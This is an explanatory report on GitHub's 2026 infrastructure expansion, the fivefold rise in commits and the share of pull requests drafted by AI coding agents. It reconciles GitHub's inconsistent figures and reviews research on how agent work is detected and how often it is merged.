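# GitHub's 2026 capacity expansion and the surge in AI-generated commits

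## What did GitHub announce in October 2026?

GitHub is a website where programmers store code, propose changes to it and test those changes. Microsoft owns it, and more than 225 million developers use it, according to Free Press Journal's *GitHub Launches Copilot Fusion, Claims To Offer Cheaper AI Coding*. In October 2026, GitHub reported that activity on the site had grown about fivefold in a year. It attributed the growth partly to AI coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run tests and submit changes with little human direction. To keep up, GitHub had added 4 million CPU cores, 160 petabytes of fast storage and 50 terabits per second of network capacity in 2026.

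In *Building Git infrastructure for agent-scale development*, a 6 October post on GitHub's engineering blog, Celenza (2026) warned that writes (operations that change stored data) were accelerating and could strain systems on which every project depends. GitHub made its larger announcement on 28 October, when it opened Universe, its annual conference, in San Francisco. That day, in *GitHub Universe 2026*, Jay Parikh (2026), an executive vice-president at Microsoft who heads its CoreAI division, set out the company's plans for GitHub to handle software from the first idea to delivery. GitHub also published *Octoverse* (2026), its yearly report on activity on its platform, the same day.

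The mood was partly apologetic. After outages in February, April and August, Parikh told the audience that GitHub had to do better and would, according to *GitHub Universe 2026* from the French site Goodtech.

### One small change, from edit to merge

The figures make little sense without the vocabulary, and the easiest way into the vocabulary is to follow a single correction through the system.

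Git is a free program that records the history of a set of files. Linus Torvalds wrote it in 2005 for the developers of the Linux operating system, who needed to work on the same code from different places without overwriting one another's work. GitHub's *Git's database internals I* (2022) describes people using Git to share code, work independently on their own machines and then combine the results. GitHub is a company that stores Git projects on its servers and has built a website, a testing service and many other tools around them.

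A repository is a program's files together with their full recorded history. A programmer working on the program has one copy of the repository on a laptop, and GitHub has another. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, points out in *git at any scale* that the two copies are the same kind of thing. The difficulty for a host is keeping enormous numbers of repositories available at once.

The programmer adds the missing letter and saves the correction as a commit. A commit is a saved set of changes of any size, along with the author, the time, a short message and a link to the previous commit. At this point the commit exists only on the laptop, not on GitHub.

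Most teams keep unfinished work away from the main version of a project, so the programmer has made the commit on a branch, a separate line of work with a name such as "fix-february". A branch is one kind of reference, which is a named pointer to one commit. Another kind is a tag, which typically marks a released version. When a programmer adds commits to a branch, Git moves the branch's pointer to the newest one.

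A push then sends the commits to the server. Git compresses the new files and commits into a packfile, the format it uses for both storage and transfer. GitHub's servers store the contents and update the reference. GitHub counts pushes and commits separately because a push can carry one commit or several hundred.

The correction is now on GitHub but not yet in the calendar program's main version. To add it there, the programmer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into the project. Colleagues can read the altered line and comment on it while automatic checks run. Continuous integration, or CI, means building and testing code automatically whenever it changes, and GitHub Actions is GitHub's service for running CI and other automated jobs. A machine fetches the code, builds the calendar program and runs its tests. Other jobs may look for security holes, enforce a consistent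 layout or search for leftover "to-do" notes.

A reviewer asks for a test that checks the spelling of all twelve months. The programmer writes one, commits it and pushes again, and the checks run a second time. Then a colleague approves the pull request and merges it. Depending on the project's settings, the merge may create another commit and start another round of tests.

By the end, GitHub has handled perhaps three commits, two pushes, one merged pull request and two or three Actions runs to add one letter and one test to the calendar program.

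An agent goes through the same steps but usually repeats them more. A person may submit a few changes in a working session, while an agent can save and send its progress repeatedly during one task, according to Sweta Kumari in the Indian newspaper Business Standard (*AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*). One developer can also run several agents at once, with one fixing a bug while another builds a new feature. Even a single improvement may involve many pushes, reads and automatic checks, according to the Spanish technology site Xataka.

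### The September figures

GitHub's headline figure was 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, which many reports rounded to 7.4 billion. Kumari gives the most complete monthly figures and takes the push count from GitHub's October engineering update. The last column below averages each count over a thirty-day month.

| Activity | September 2026 | Compared with a year earlier | Average per second |
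|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 7.38 billion | more than 5 times | about 2,850 |
| Pushes | 3.35 billion | 4.9 times | about 1,290 |
| Merged pull requests | growth only | nearly 4 times | – |
| GitHub Actions runs | 3.26 billion | more than 4 times | about 1,260 |

On average, GitHub receives well over ten thousand commits roughly every ten seconds. The averages understate the load its servers have to handle, because traffic comes in peaks.

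Octoverse covers the twelve months from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026 and leaves out spam, GitHub's own staff and identifiable bots, according to *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* on the Japanese site @IT. Over that period GitHub counted 34.3 billion commits, 17.9 billion pushes and 1.3 billion merged pull requests. September alone accounts for more than a fifth of those commits, compared with about a twelfth if they had been spread evenly over the year.

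Each push contained an average of 2.2 commits. The number of Actions runs was close to the number of pushes, but the two don't correspond one to one. Many repositories have no automatic checks, others start several jobs for every push, and some jobs run on a timer even if the code hasn't changed.

Kumari reads the rise in merges as a sign that the growth extends beyond writing code, since more changes are also being merged into projects. That seems right, but merges grew more slowly than commits, and the totals don't show why. Changes may now take more commits to finish, more proposals may be rejected, or more people may be working in their own repositories, where an owner can push to the main branch without opening a pull request.

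A commit may contain one corrected letter or ten thousand new lines, so the number of commits measures how often people and programs saved their work, not how much code they wrote. It also does not measure how useful the work was, because a failed experiment, the attempt to repair it and its deletion count as three commits.

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, uses commit counts to compare coding activity between countries, and its *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (2026) calls them a useful proxy for that activity. They are not a good measure of output, or of AI's share of it. GitHub's numbers don't show whether AI now writes most code, though Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* opens with that question and presents them as the exact figures behind the belief that it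 does. GitHub's best-known figure on agents, that they drafted the first version of more than 40% of September's pull requests, counts proposals, not lines of code.

### What GitHub added

A CPU core is one processing unit of a general-purpose processor and can run its own sequence of instructions. A laptop's processor may have around ten cores and a large server's more than a hundred, so 4 million cores would require far fewer than 4 million processors, as Xataka cautions. At 128 cores per chip, it would take about 31,000 chips. The real number depends on the hardware and on how the cores are counted, since cloud companies often rent out "virtual" cores, two of which can share one physical core. The press reports do not specify which kind GitHub meant.

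These are general-purpose cores, not the specialised chips that companies use to train and run large AI models. They do the work that comes after an agent writes code, such as receiving a push, sending files to a test machine or running the tests.

A petabyte is a million gigabytes, so 160 petabytes would fill the one-terabyte drives of 160,000 laptops. Goodtech describes the new storage as flash, which keeps data on chips with no moving parts, so servers can fetch small, scattered pieces quickly. The added storage averages 40 gigabytes per new core.

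Network capacity is the amount of data that connections can carry each second, measured in bits. A terabit is a trillion bits, and a byte is eight bits. The additional 50 terabits per second equal the combined top speed of 50,000 one-gigabit home connections. At full rate, the added capacity could move all 160 petabytes in just over seven hours.

Xataka is careful to present all three numbers as additions, not as GitHub's total capacity. Without the total, readers can't tell whether 4 million cores doubled GitHub's computing power or multiplied it by ten, or whether capacity grew as fast as traffic. It is also unclear how GitHub divided the cores between storing code and testing it. *GitHub refuerza Copilot combinando modelos de IA y reforzando su infraestructura*, in the Spanish newspaper El Español, lists extra computing for GitHub Actions separately from the 4 million cores, which would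 make the full expansion larger than the headline figure.

The press disagreed about whether the expansion had already happened. El Español wrote that GitHub "prepara" (is preparing) an expansion of 4 million cores, but almost everyone else used the past tense. Frank Hüber of the German site ComputerBase, citing Parikh's post, reports that GitHub said it had added the cores and the storage in 2026 (Hüber, in *GitHub*). Kumari, Tom's Hardware and Xataka also describe capacity that GitHub added during 2026.

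The past tense is very probably correct. These outlets all relied on GitHub's own statements, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, but El Español is more likely to have misread those statements than four others are to have made the same mistake. ServerNews' *GitHub перевела 99,99999 % репозиториев в облако Azure*, a Russian report of 22 October, says that over the previous year GitHub had placed copies of all but about one in ten million of its repositories in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, while keeping copies in its own data centres. A second copy of nearly everything needs storage that is already running, which is some further evidence for the past tense. It does not prove that all 4 million cores were in use by the end of October, and "added" could include machines that GitHub had secured but not yet put under load.

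El Español's version may stem from the fact that the same announcement also covered unfinished work. GitHub was due to complete its move to several Azure regions in early 2027, and its engineers were still rebuilding the way it stores Git data so that storage and computing could grow separately.

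## Do GitHub's growth figures agree with one another?

GitHub's growth figures agree only partly. The annual totals in Octoverse 2026 fit together well because GitHub calculated them all in the same way, but comparing one of them with a number GitHub released at another time gives conflicting growth rates. Depending on which two numbers one compares, commits grew by about 9%, nearly threefold, more than fivefold or fourteenfold.

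GitHub released these counts at different times. In Octoverse 2025, it reported nearly 1 billion commits for the year. Kyle Daigle, the company's chief operating officer, gave a weekly figure in the spring of 2026, which the programmer Willison (2026) quoted on a blog on 4 April. In August, GitHub released two monthly figures while explaining an outage, which Engadget reported in *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*. GitHub's engineers gave the September numbers in October. The annual totals come from Octoverse 2026, whose three-year table appears in Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom* (2026).

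| Period | Commits | Pushes | Repositories covered | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to September 2024 | 10.0 billion | 5.2 billion | public and private | Octoverse 2026 |
| Year to August 2025 | 986 million (GitHub uses both names) | same figure | public, by default | Octoverse 2025 |
| August 2025 | nearly 100 million | – | public, by default | Octoverse 2025 |
| Calendar 2025 | close to 5 billion, "sent and received" | – | public, without China and Hong Kong | WIPO, April 2026 |
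| Year to September 2025 | 12.9 billion | 6.7 billion | public and private | Octoverse 2026 |
| One week, about the start of April 2026 | 275 million | – | unclear | Daigle |
| April 2026 | 1.4 billion | – | unclear | GitHub, August 2026 |
| "August" 2026 | 2.9 billion | – | unclear | GitHub, August 2026 |
| September 2026 | 7.38 billion | 3.35 billion | unclear | GitHub's engineers, October 2026 |
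| Year to September 2026 | 34.3 billion | 17.9 billion | public and private | Octoverse 2026 |

### What the old billion measured

The 986 million row causes most of the confusion. Octoverse 2025 calls the figure a number of commits, while GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* uses "pushes" in the title and "commits" in the text. The figure is almost certainly a number of pushes, because Octoverse 2025 also gives a monthly average of 82.19 million pushes, which comes to 986 million over twelve months.

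One push can carry several commits, so the mislabelling makes the old total look too small. But it can't explain the whole gap, because GitHub's current total for 2025 is 6.7 billion pushes, nearly seven times the old total.

Private repositories probably account for most of the remainder. According to the methodology notes in Octoverse 2025, its metrics cover public activity unless otherwise noted, and the 986 million has no such note. In the same report, GitHub counted 1.12 billion contributions to public repositories and 4.97 billion to private ones, so about 18.5% were public. (A contribution can be a push, a comment, a review, or the opening of an issue or pull request.) The old push count is about 15% of the new one, close to what one would expect if it excluded private repositories.

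Computing time on GitHub Actions gives a similar result. In Octoverse 2025, GitHub reported 11.5 billion free minutes in public projects, or roughly 220 million a week. Daigle's figure for 2025 was 1 billion minutes a week. In the same statement, Daigle seems to have used a broad count for Actions and a public-only count for commits.

Octoverse 2025 attributes 518.7 million merged pull requests to public repositories, which is hard to reconcile with GitHub's other figures. A later GitHub report, which generally covers private repositories too, gives a 2025 total of 538 million, only slightly more. Opening a pull request also counts as a contribution, and 518.7 million pull requests plus 986 million pushes exceed the total of 1.12 billion public contributions. The pull-request figure probably included private repositories, in which case GitHub did not follow its own "public unless noted" rule.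 The 986 million figure is still very likely to be public-only, but this possible exception means it isn't certain.

WIPO's count is further evidence that GitHub's earlier figure of a billion was not a count of commits. WIPO also covers only public projects and excludes automated activity that would produce "non-productive" commits, yet it counts close to 5 billion for 2025. The United States alone has 1.06 billion, more than GitHub's supposed total for the world. WIPO adds together the commits that each country's projects send and receive, so it may count many of them twice, but half its total would still be about 2.5 billion.

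For Octoverse 2026, GitHub recalculated 2024 and 2025 using matching definitions and twelve-month windows, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started* (2026). It also moved the start of its reporting year from September to October. Octoverse 2025 counted nearly 100 million commits (or pushes) in August 2025. GitHub's engineers later put September 2026 at 3.35 billion pushes, 4.9 times the figure a year earlier, which implies about 684 million in September 2025. The gap between August and September 2025 reflects a change in how GitHub counts, not a sevenfold rise in traffic.

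The change hardly affected the growth rate before 2026. Activity rose 25% in 2025 under the old count, while commits and pushes each rose 29% under the new one.

The recalculated totals are therefore the right ones for comparing whole years. In the year to September 2026, commits and pushes both grew by a factor of about 2.7, and merged pull requests by about 2.4. @IT reports that contributions to public repositories grew by a factor of about 2.2, from 1.12 billion to 2.5 billion. This growth is very fast by GitHub's own standards, but far less than fourteenfold.

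### Fourteenfold growth in April

Daigle's statement contained the figures behind the fourteenfold claim. Daigle said there were 1 billion commits in 2025 and now 275 million a week, a pace that would produce 14 billion in 2026 if it held. Daigle added that it wouldn't, meaning that growth would speed up.

The arithmetic is correct, since 275 million times 52 is 14.3 billion, but the 1 billion figure is a problem. If it counted public pushes and the 275 million counted commits in all repositories, their ratio has no clear meaning. A pace of 14 billion is about 9% higher than the recalculated 12.9 billion commits for 2025.

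Other data from the same months suggest growth well short of fourteenfold. Help Net Security's *Open-source collaboration is growing worldwide and putting pressure on maintainers* (2026) reports figures from GitHub's Innovation Graph, a public dataset on activity by country. Pushes and pull requests that developers sent to public repositories in other economies rose 16% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. That was the second-fastest quarterly rise since 2020, behind the 21% rise in spring 2020, early in the pandemic. This figure covers only public, cross-border work, so private activity could have grown much faster. Even so, a fourteenfold rise across the site would be hard to reconcile with a 16% rise in this part of it.

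Daigle was right that commits would rise, but the forecast of 14 billion was far too low. GitHub recorded 7.38 billion in September alone.

### Sixfold growth by September

The two descriptions of September's growth differ much less. Tom's Hardware wrote that commits had grown sixfold in a year, while Kumari and EconoTimes both wrote "more than five times".

Sixfold growth to 7.38 billion commits implies 1.23 billion in September 2025, while growth of "more than five times" implies fewer than 1.48 billion. The two descriptions are compatible. Growth of 5.7 times, for example, is more than fivefold, rounds to six, and would put September 2025 at about 1.29 billion.

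The lower part of that range fits the annual total slightly better. The year to September 2025 averaged 1.08 billion commits a month. If commits had grown at a steady 29% a year, the final month would have had about 1.21 billion. A late acceleration in 2025 could have pushed that figure higher.

Taken at face value, GitHub's figures imply an odd pattern in which nearly all of the year's growth in commits happened in five months. GitHub's figure for April 2026 is 1.4 billion commits, which is between 5% lower and 14% higher than in September 2025, depending on which end of the range is used. Commits then grew more than fivefold between April and September 2026.

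GitHub describes a more gradual rise. According to @IT, it says in Octoverse 2026 that the increase began in January and steepened around June. GitHub links the June surge to better models, agents that can keep track of work over several days, and wider use of remote execution in the cloud, but EconoTimes notes that the company did not attribute the increase to any one factor.

### Why the months don't add up to the year

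Tom's Hardware presents the monthly figures as one series, with 1.4 billion commits in April, 2.9 billion in August and 7.4 billion in September. That would mean monthly commits rose to about two and a half times their August level in September. GitHub has described no such jump, and the series is also inconsistent with the total for the year.

The next table uses April's commit count for each month from October 2025 to March 2026. This probably overstates those months' commits, since Daigle's figure of 275 million a week comes to less than 1.2 billion over thirty days.

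| Months | Commits |
|---|---|
| October 2025 to March 2026, at 1.4 billion each | 8.4 billion |
| April 2026 | 1.4 billion |
| September 2026 | 7.38 billion |
| Remainder, May to August 2026 | 17.1 billion |
| Octoverse total | 34.3 billion |

The remainder averages about 4.3 billion commits a month for May to August. If August had only 2.9 billion, May to July must have averaged more than 4.7 billion. Commits would then have risen sharply in May, fallen by well over a third in August and more than doubled in September. But GitHub blamed the August outage on a new peak in traffic.

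Shifting the commits to earlier months doesn't reconcile the figures. Even if May, June, July and August each had 2.9 billion, the yearly total would be about 5.5 billion short, and October to March would have to average 2.3 billion a month to make up the difference. That is far above GitHub's figure for April and above any level consistent with the September comparison for the previous autumn.

The 2.9 billion figure may be for an earlier month. It can't cover all of August, because GitHub released it in the week of the outage, which Xataka dates to 17 August. If it were July's count, August would need 8.4 billion commits, more than September's 7.38 billion, even if May and June had been as busy as July. If it were June's count, July and August would each need roughly 6 billion, which fits both September's total and the steep rise that GitHub places around June. But GitHub would then have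 been using a figure well over a month old to explain an outage during a period when traffic was doubling.

The counts may also exclude different things. Octoverse filters out spam, staff activity and bots, but the operations and engineering teams may count everything that arrives, because they have to keep the servers running. That difference alone would make the mismatch worse. If September's 7.38 billion includes bots, September contributed less than that to the Octoverse total, so the other months must have contributed more. Exclusions could explain the gap only if the August figure leaves out even more than Octoverse does. It might cover only some kinds of repository, for example, though that would be a strange choice for a statement about the load on the whole site.

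A third possibility is that GitHub again mixed up commits and pushes. If April's 1.4 billion and August's 2.9 billion were pushes, the figures would be consistent. Subtracting them and September's 3.35 billion from the year's 17.9 billion pushes leaves 10.25 billion for the other nine months, or 1.14 billion a month. Six of those months came before April, so if pushes were rising, their average should be a little below April's 1.4 billion. The same calculation for commits gives an average of 2.5 billion, far above April's figure. The increase from August to September would also be about 16%, rather than two and a half times.

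This reading would mean that growth was well under way by April, which fits GitHub's statement that the rise began in January. If Daigle's 275 million a week were pushes too, the annual pace of 14 billion would be about twice the recalculated 2025 total of 6.7 billion pushes, rather than 9% above that year's total for commits. Actions minutes had also roughly doubled by April, from 1 billion a week in 2025 to 2.1 billion.

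This remains a conjecture based on arithmetic. GitHub used the word "commits" each time, and Actions minutes can double for other reasons, such as longer tests. The main evidence that such a slip could happen is that GitHub made the same one with the 986 million figure.

GitHub's Actions figures also use similar names for different units. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, gives the Octoverse total of 45.4 billion job runs for the year, an average of 3.8 billion a month. GitHub's engineers counted only 3.26 billion Actions runs in September, though it should have been one of the busiest months. The two figures probably count different things, because a single Actions run can contain several jobs.

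The yearly push total gives some reason to trust the Octoverse figures over the August one. Octoverse shows about 1.9 commits per push in each of its three years. If pushes from October to April stayed at September 2025's level of 684 million a month, reaching the yearly total would take about 2.4 billion a month from May to August. At 1.9 commits per push, that is roughly 4.6 billion commits a month, close to the 4.3 billion that the commit total requires. Both totals come from the same report and would share any mistake in its filters, but they make it hard to believe that GitHub received only 2.9 billion commits a month, as Octoverse counts them, at the height of the summer.

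## How much of the growth comes from AI agents?

AI agents account for at least half of the growth in pull requests between March and September 2026, and perhaps as much as nine-tenths. The lower figure follows from counts in Octoverse 2026. The upper figure assumes that GitHub fails to detect much AI work, which is likely but hard to prove. A similar estimate isn't possible for commits, because GitHub has published the agent share only for pull requests.

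### The traces that agents leave

An agent running on a programmer's laptop often commits under the programmer's name, so counting agents' work requires other clues. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories on GitHub and other hosts and sorted the clues into four kinds.

Some agents commit from their own accounts, which is the clearest trace of their work. Others add a line to the commit message, such as a "Co-authored-by" line naming Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Aider, an open-source agent, puts its name in brackets after the developer's. Some tools leave almost nothing in the commits, and the only trace is a configuration file in the repository, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that sets up the agent or gives it instructions.

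Each way of detecting AI agents' commits misses many of them. In data up to the autumn of 2025, Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits with signs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They found only 28,154 of these, or 3.3%, by searching for its bot account, and identified the rest from lines in commit messages. Even the full count is a minimum, since developers can delete those lines. In an older snapshot, they found settings for the Cursor editor in 28,909 projects but no commits with Cursor's mark. For Aider, they found 25,215 commits but only four configuration files in the whole collection.

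Estimates of agent activity also depend on whether one searches commits or pull requests. Codex, OpenAI's agent, appears in 814,522 pull requests but only 843 commits, while Claude Code appears in 886,122 commits but only 5,137 pull requests, according to the summary of the census in *The Agent Ecosystem Impact Report* (Vaughan, 2026). Searching only pull requests would miss 79% of the Claude Code adopters that appear in commits.

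These clues can also overcount agent use. A co-author line looks the same whether the agent wrote the whole change or tidied one function. A configuration file may sit unused or may have been copied with a template. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), which examined 22,854 popular and active repositories, treats such a file as a sign of presence and not of use. Khosravani and Mockus found traces of Claude in the commits of 63.6% of the projects that had Claude files. The remaining projects may have used Claude without leaving traces, or hardly used it.

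Public traces like these are useful for comparing methods, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much code agents write. The census recorded about 320,000 agent commits a month, which would be around one in 4,400 of the commits GitHub reported for April 2026. That share is implausibly low given GitHub's other figures.

GitHub is better placed than outsiders to detect agent activity because it runs the servers and can see private repositories. Rojas reports that GitHub's headline figure covers pull requests whose first draft came from a detectable agent, and that GitHub describes the detected share as a minimum. Press accounts of Octoverse don't list the signals that make an agent "detectable". It is also unclear from them whether GitHub counted agents that work through bot accounts, since Octoverse excludes identifiable bots.

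### From 17% to more than 40%

Detected agents drafted 17% of the pull requests on GitHub in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. GitHub put the number of agent-drafted pull requests in September at 110 million, about six times the number in March. An earlier DonanımHaber article, *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub'ı vurdu*, citing the news site The Information, gives about 4 million AI pull requests for September 2025 and more than 17 million for March 2026, which fits GitHub's figures well.

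A sixth of 110 million is about 18 million. If that was 17% of March's pull requests, the total for March was about 108 million. September's total was less than 275 million, since 110 million was more than 40% of it.

| Pull requests | March 2026 | September 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started by a detected agent | 18 million | 110 million | 92 million |
| All others | 90 million | up to 165 million | up to 75 million |
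| Total | 108 million | up to 275 million | up to 167 million |

Detected agents account for 92 million of an increase of at most 167 million, or 55%. Rounding in GitHub's figures could change this by a couple of percentage points. A higher share in September would raise it more. At 45%, the total would be 244 million and agents would account for two-thirds of the increase.

The same calculation over a full year is rougher but gives a similar result. If the number of pull requests opened grew as fast as the number merged, which rose nearly fourfold according to Kumari's figures, then about 70 million were opened in September 2025, about 4 million of them by agents. Agents would then account for slightly more than half of the year's growth.

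That leaves up to 75 million extra requests with no detected agent, an increase of as much as 84% in six months. Ordinary automation explains little of this increase. The best-known example is Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates to the outside code a project uses. It had just over 30 million merged pull requests in the Octoverse year, @IT reports, or about 2% of all merges.

New developers explain more of the growth. The United States and India, the two largest countries on the site, each gained over 10 million developers in a year, reaching 38.3 million (growth of at least 35%) and 32 million (at least 45%). The average developer also took part in 10% more repositories. But these increases took twelve months, and beginners seldom open as many pull requests as experienced developers, so these increases fall well short of explaining 84% growth in six months.

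Undetected AI work probably makes up much of the difference. Merged pull requests grew by about 34% in the year to September 2025, when agents were still rare. At that pace, requests without a detected agent would have grown from 90 million in March to about 104 million by September, about 61 million below the ceiling in the table. If AI produced all 61 million, its share of the total increase would be about 92%.

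This is an upper estimate that rests on the assumption that people would otherwise have carried on as before, which they may not have. For example, someone who learned to program with a chatbot's help and then wrote a change by hand would be a new human contributor brought in by AI. Counting agents' drafts could not settle how to classify that contribution.

Another clue is that about 55% of all commits since June came from new repositories, according to @IT. Agents are especially common in these. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found adoption more than twice as high in new projects as in the team's earlier sample, and a larger share of AI-assisted commits. The earlier study, *Agentic Much?* (2026), had put adoption at between 22% and 29% of projects, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Agentic Very Much*. Vaughan also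 notes that the team saw strong signs that its methods still missed a significant part of agents' activity.

Commits to older repositories also grew, whatever the cause. If the 55% share held in September, older repositories received about 3.3 billion commits that month, more than twice what the entire site received a year earlier.

Outside counts give lower agent shares than GitHub's.

| Source | What it covers | Agent share |
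|---|---|---|
| GitHub, September 2026 | public and private repositories | more than 40% of pull requests |
| Amplifying, to 27 September 2026 | a sample from public repositories | 32.5% of pull requests |
| AI World, May 2026 | 1 million repositories of critical open-source software | 10% of pull requests |

Amplifying's *Agent Trends* tracks six agents through their accounts and declared marks. From mid-May to late October, it counted an average of about 138,000 agent pull requests each weekday, roughly two-thirds of them from Claude Code. That is about 4 million a month, a small fraction of GitHub's 110 million, so most of what GitHub detects must be in private repositories or depend on signals that outsiders can't see.

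AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) found that agents' share in critical projects was low but, as elsewhere, had risen, from 2% in October 2025. Maintainers of software that many other programs rely on tend to be cautious, so one would expect agents to be adopted late there.

Microsoft's own numbers also differ. ETN's *Microsoftin data*, citing the company's AI Diffusion report, says agent pull requests rose from 83,000 to 2.3 million over ten months, which is far below the figure of about 17 million that GitHub and The Information give for March. The report probably covers only public repositories, since it counts 380 million pushes for the whole first quarter of 2026, while figures from GitHub's engineers imply nearly 700 million for September 2025 alone.

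### Are AI repositories eight times as active?

Octoverse also reports that, among repositories created during the year, those with an agent configuration file averaged eight times as many commits as those without one. Tom's Hardware presented this as a comparison between repositories that start with AI and "handcrafted" ones.

The projects without an agent instruction file still include plenty of AI work, because many people use an agent and never write instructions for it. The measured gap between projects with and without the file could therefore be smaller than the real gap between AI projects and human ones.

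Other differences between the groups have the opposite effect, and they are probably larger. A person who writes a page of instructions for an agent is usually planning a real project. New repositories without such a file include homework, tutorial copies and quickly abandoned experiments, many with only a commit or two. A project can also become busy first, leading its owner to add a configuration file to cope. Agents also commit often, so the same feature may take twenty commits instead of three.

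Averages can hide large differences between projects. In the census by Khosravani and Mockus, the median project with Claude files had three distinct versions of them, while the most extreme had 5,820. If commits follow a similar pattern, a small number of repositories running agents around the clock could produce most of the eightfold gap, and the typical project with a configuration file might commit about as often as one without.

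Rojas reports that GitHub calls the gap a correlation, and EconoTimes cautions that the comparison doesn't show that the file caused the gap. A better test would follow repositories before and after they adopted an agent and compare them with similar repositories that didn't adopt one.

The figure still helps show where the load comes from. If one new repository in ten had a configuration file, and those repositories averaged eight times as many commits as the others, they would produce 47% of the commits in new repositories. GitHub has to store those commits whether or not the file had anything to do with them.

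### What merge rates measure

At GitHub Universe, Parikh said, "Completed work, not more code, is the output that matters." The closest measure of completed work in Octoverse is the share of pull requests that developers merge within two weeks. From February to September, that share rose from 83% to 90% for pull requests with agent involvement and stayed at about 86% for the rest.

Agents' proposals went from slightly less likely to slightly more likely to succeed while their number multiplied. Better models are an obvious explanation. AI World also found that the share of rejected contributions had fallen in the projects it tracked.

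But a merge shows only that somebody with the authority to accept a change accepted it, and that is often the person who asked for it. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology examined 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025, all in repositories with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). In 78.9% of cases, a single developer reviewed the agent's code, fixed it where necessary and merged it, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). If the growth since then has come largely from people running agents in their own new repositories, the merge rate would rise even if the quality of the code stayed the same.

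Merge rates also depend heavily on the project. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 941 performance fixes written by AI agents. Developers accepted 33% of the fixes in repositories that had previously merged at most 40% of their agent pull requests, and 84% in repositories that had merged over 90%. Some of this difference may exist because agents do better work in projects with good tests or simple tasks. But a site-wide merge rate could rise just because more pull requests go to projects that accept nearly all of them.

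Most independent research on the question uses AIDev, a public dataset that Li et al. (2026) describe. It contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents, which its compilers identified from bot accounts, labels and commit metadata, as *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains. Researchers usually work with a subset of 33,596 requests from 2,807 repositories with at least 100 stars. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) compared that subset with human pull requests, leaving out any that were still open. Vaughan gives the results:

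| Author | Accepted | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 85.8% | 20,993 |
| Humans | 82.6% | 6,149 |
| Cursor | 74.6% | 1,347 |
| Claude Code | 71.3% | 380 |
| Devin | 55.5% | 4,673 |
| Copilot | 55.0% | 3,891 |

Together, the agents had an acceptance rate of about 77%, not far below the human rate. Without Codex, it drops to 58%. Vaughan credits Codex's isolated workspace and its use of project instructions, but the difference may come from which failures are counted. With Copilot, a maintainer assigns a task and the agent opens the pull request itself, so failed attempts are included in the statistics. A developer who sees a draft before opening a pull request can discard a bad one, and it is never counted.

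The rates also depend heavily on how researchers filter the data. Copilot's rate is 55% in the table, 45% in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), and 68% in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), which kept only closed requests that someone other than their creator had reviewed or commented on. All three figures come from AIDev. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counted 6,774 merged requests and 4,274 rejected ones in repositories with at least 500 stars, a merge rate of 61%.

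Bug fixes appear to be harder for agents than most other work. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects rejected 46% of 3,225 proposed fixes from Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude. Documentation is easier: projects accepted 92% of Codex's documentation work, compared with an average of 83% across all its work.

A fairer comparison uses pull requests from the same developers, made with and without an agent. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, a lower rate than for human requests from the same authors and projects, as *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) notes. They merged 54.9% of those accepted requests without changes, so about 46% of all the requests were merged exactly as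 submitted.

Rejection is also weak evidence about code quality. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* reports that in one hand-checked set of rejected agent requests, the main causes were reviewers who abandoned the request, duplicates of other work, and failing builds or tests. Only the last has much to do with the code itself. Vaughan reports that 67.9% of the rejected agent requests in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* had no explicit reviewer feedback. When reviewers did give feedback, some complaints came up only for agents: the change was too large to review, it solved no real problem, or the reviewer didn't trust AI-generated code.

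Data on whether merged code later breaks, and how soon somebody has to rewrite it, would settle the matter. Raida and Hou's data don't include reversals or follow-up fixes. Nearly all the AIDev studies also describe agents from 2025, which are much weaker than those behind September's 110 million requests. The studies are good evidence that merge rates mislead, but they are not a reliable guide to how well agents write code now.

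### The people who have to read it

With agents, the amount of code has grown faster than the number of people who review it. Raida and Hou found that even small teams with more than 30 agent pull requests in three months mostly left the reviewing to one person. Such teams were unusual at the time. The median repository had one or two agent pull requests in the whole period. Repositories with one to five contributors averaged 50.2, but a few very heavy users raised that average.

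Agent-started pull requests also tend to be broader. In Octoverse, about 87% of them changed more than one file, compared with 79% of other pull requests. Broader requests usually take more reading to review, because the reviewer has to work out how the changed files affect one another.

In a 2026 study that Vaughan summarises, Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek tried to isolate how agents affect reviewing. They followed 11,097 GitHub repositories from January 2023 to May 2026. Because projects adopted agents at different times, the researchers could compare changes in a repository after adoption with changes over the same months in repositories without agents. The comparison is reliable only if both groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends, which may not hold if projects adopt agents just as they are about to grow.

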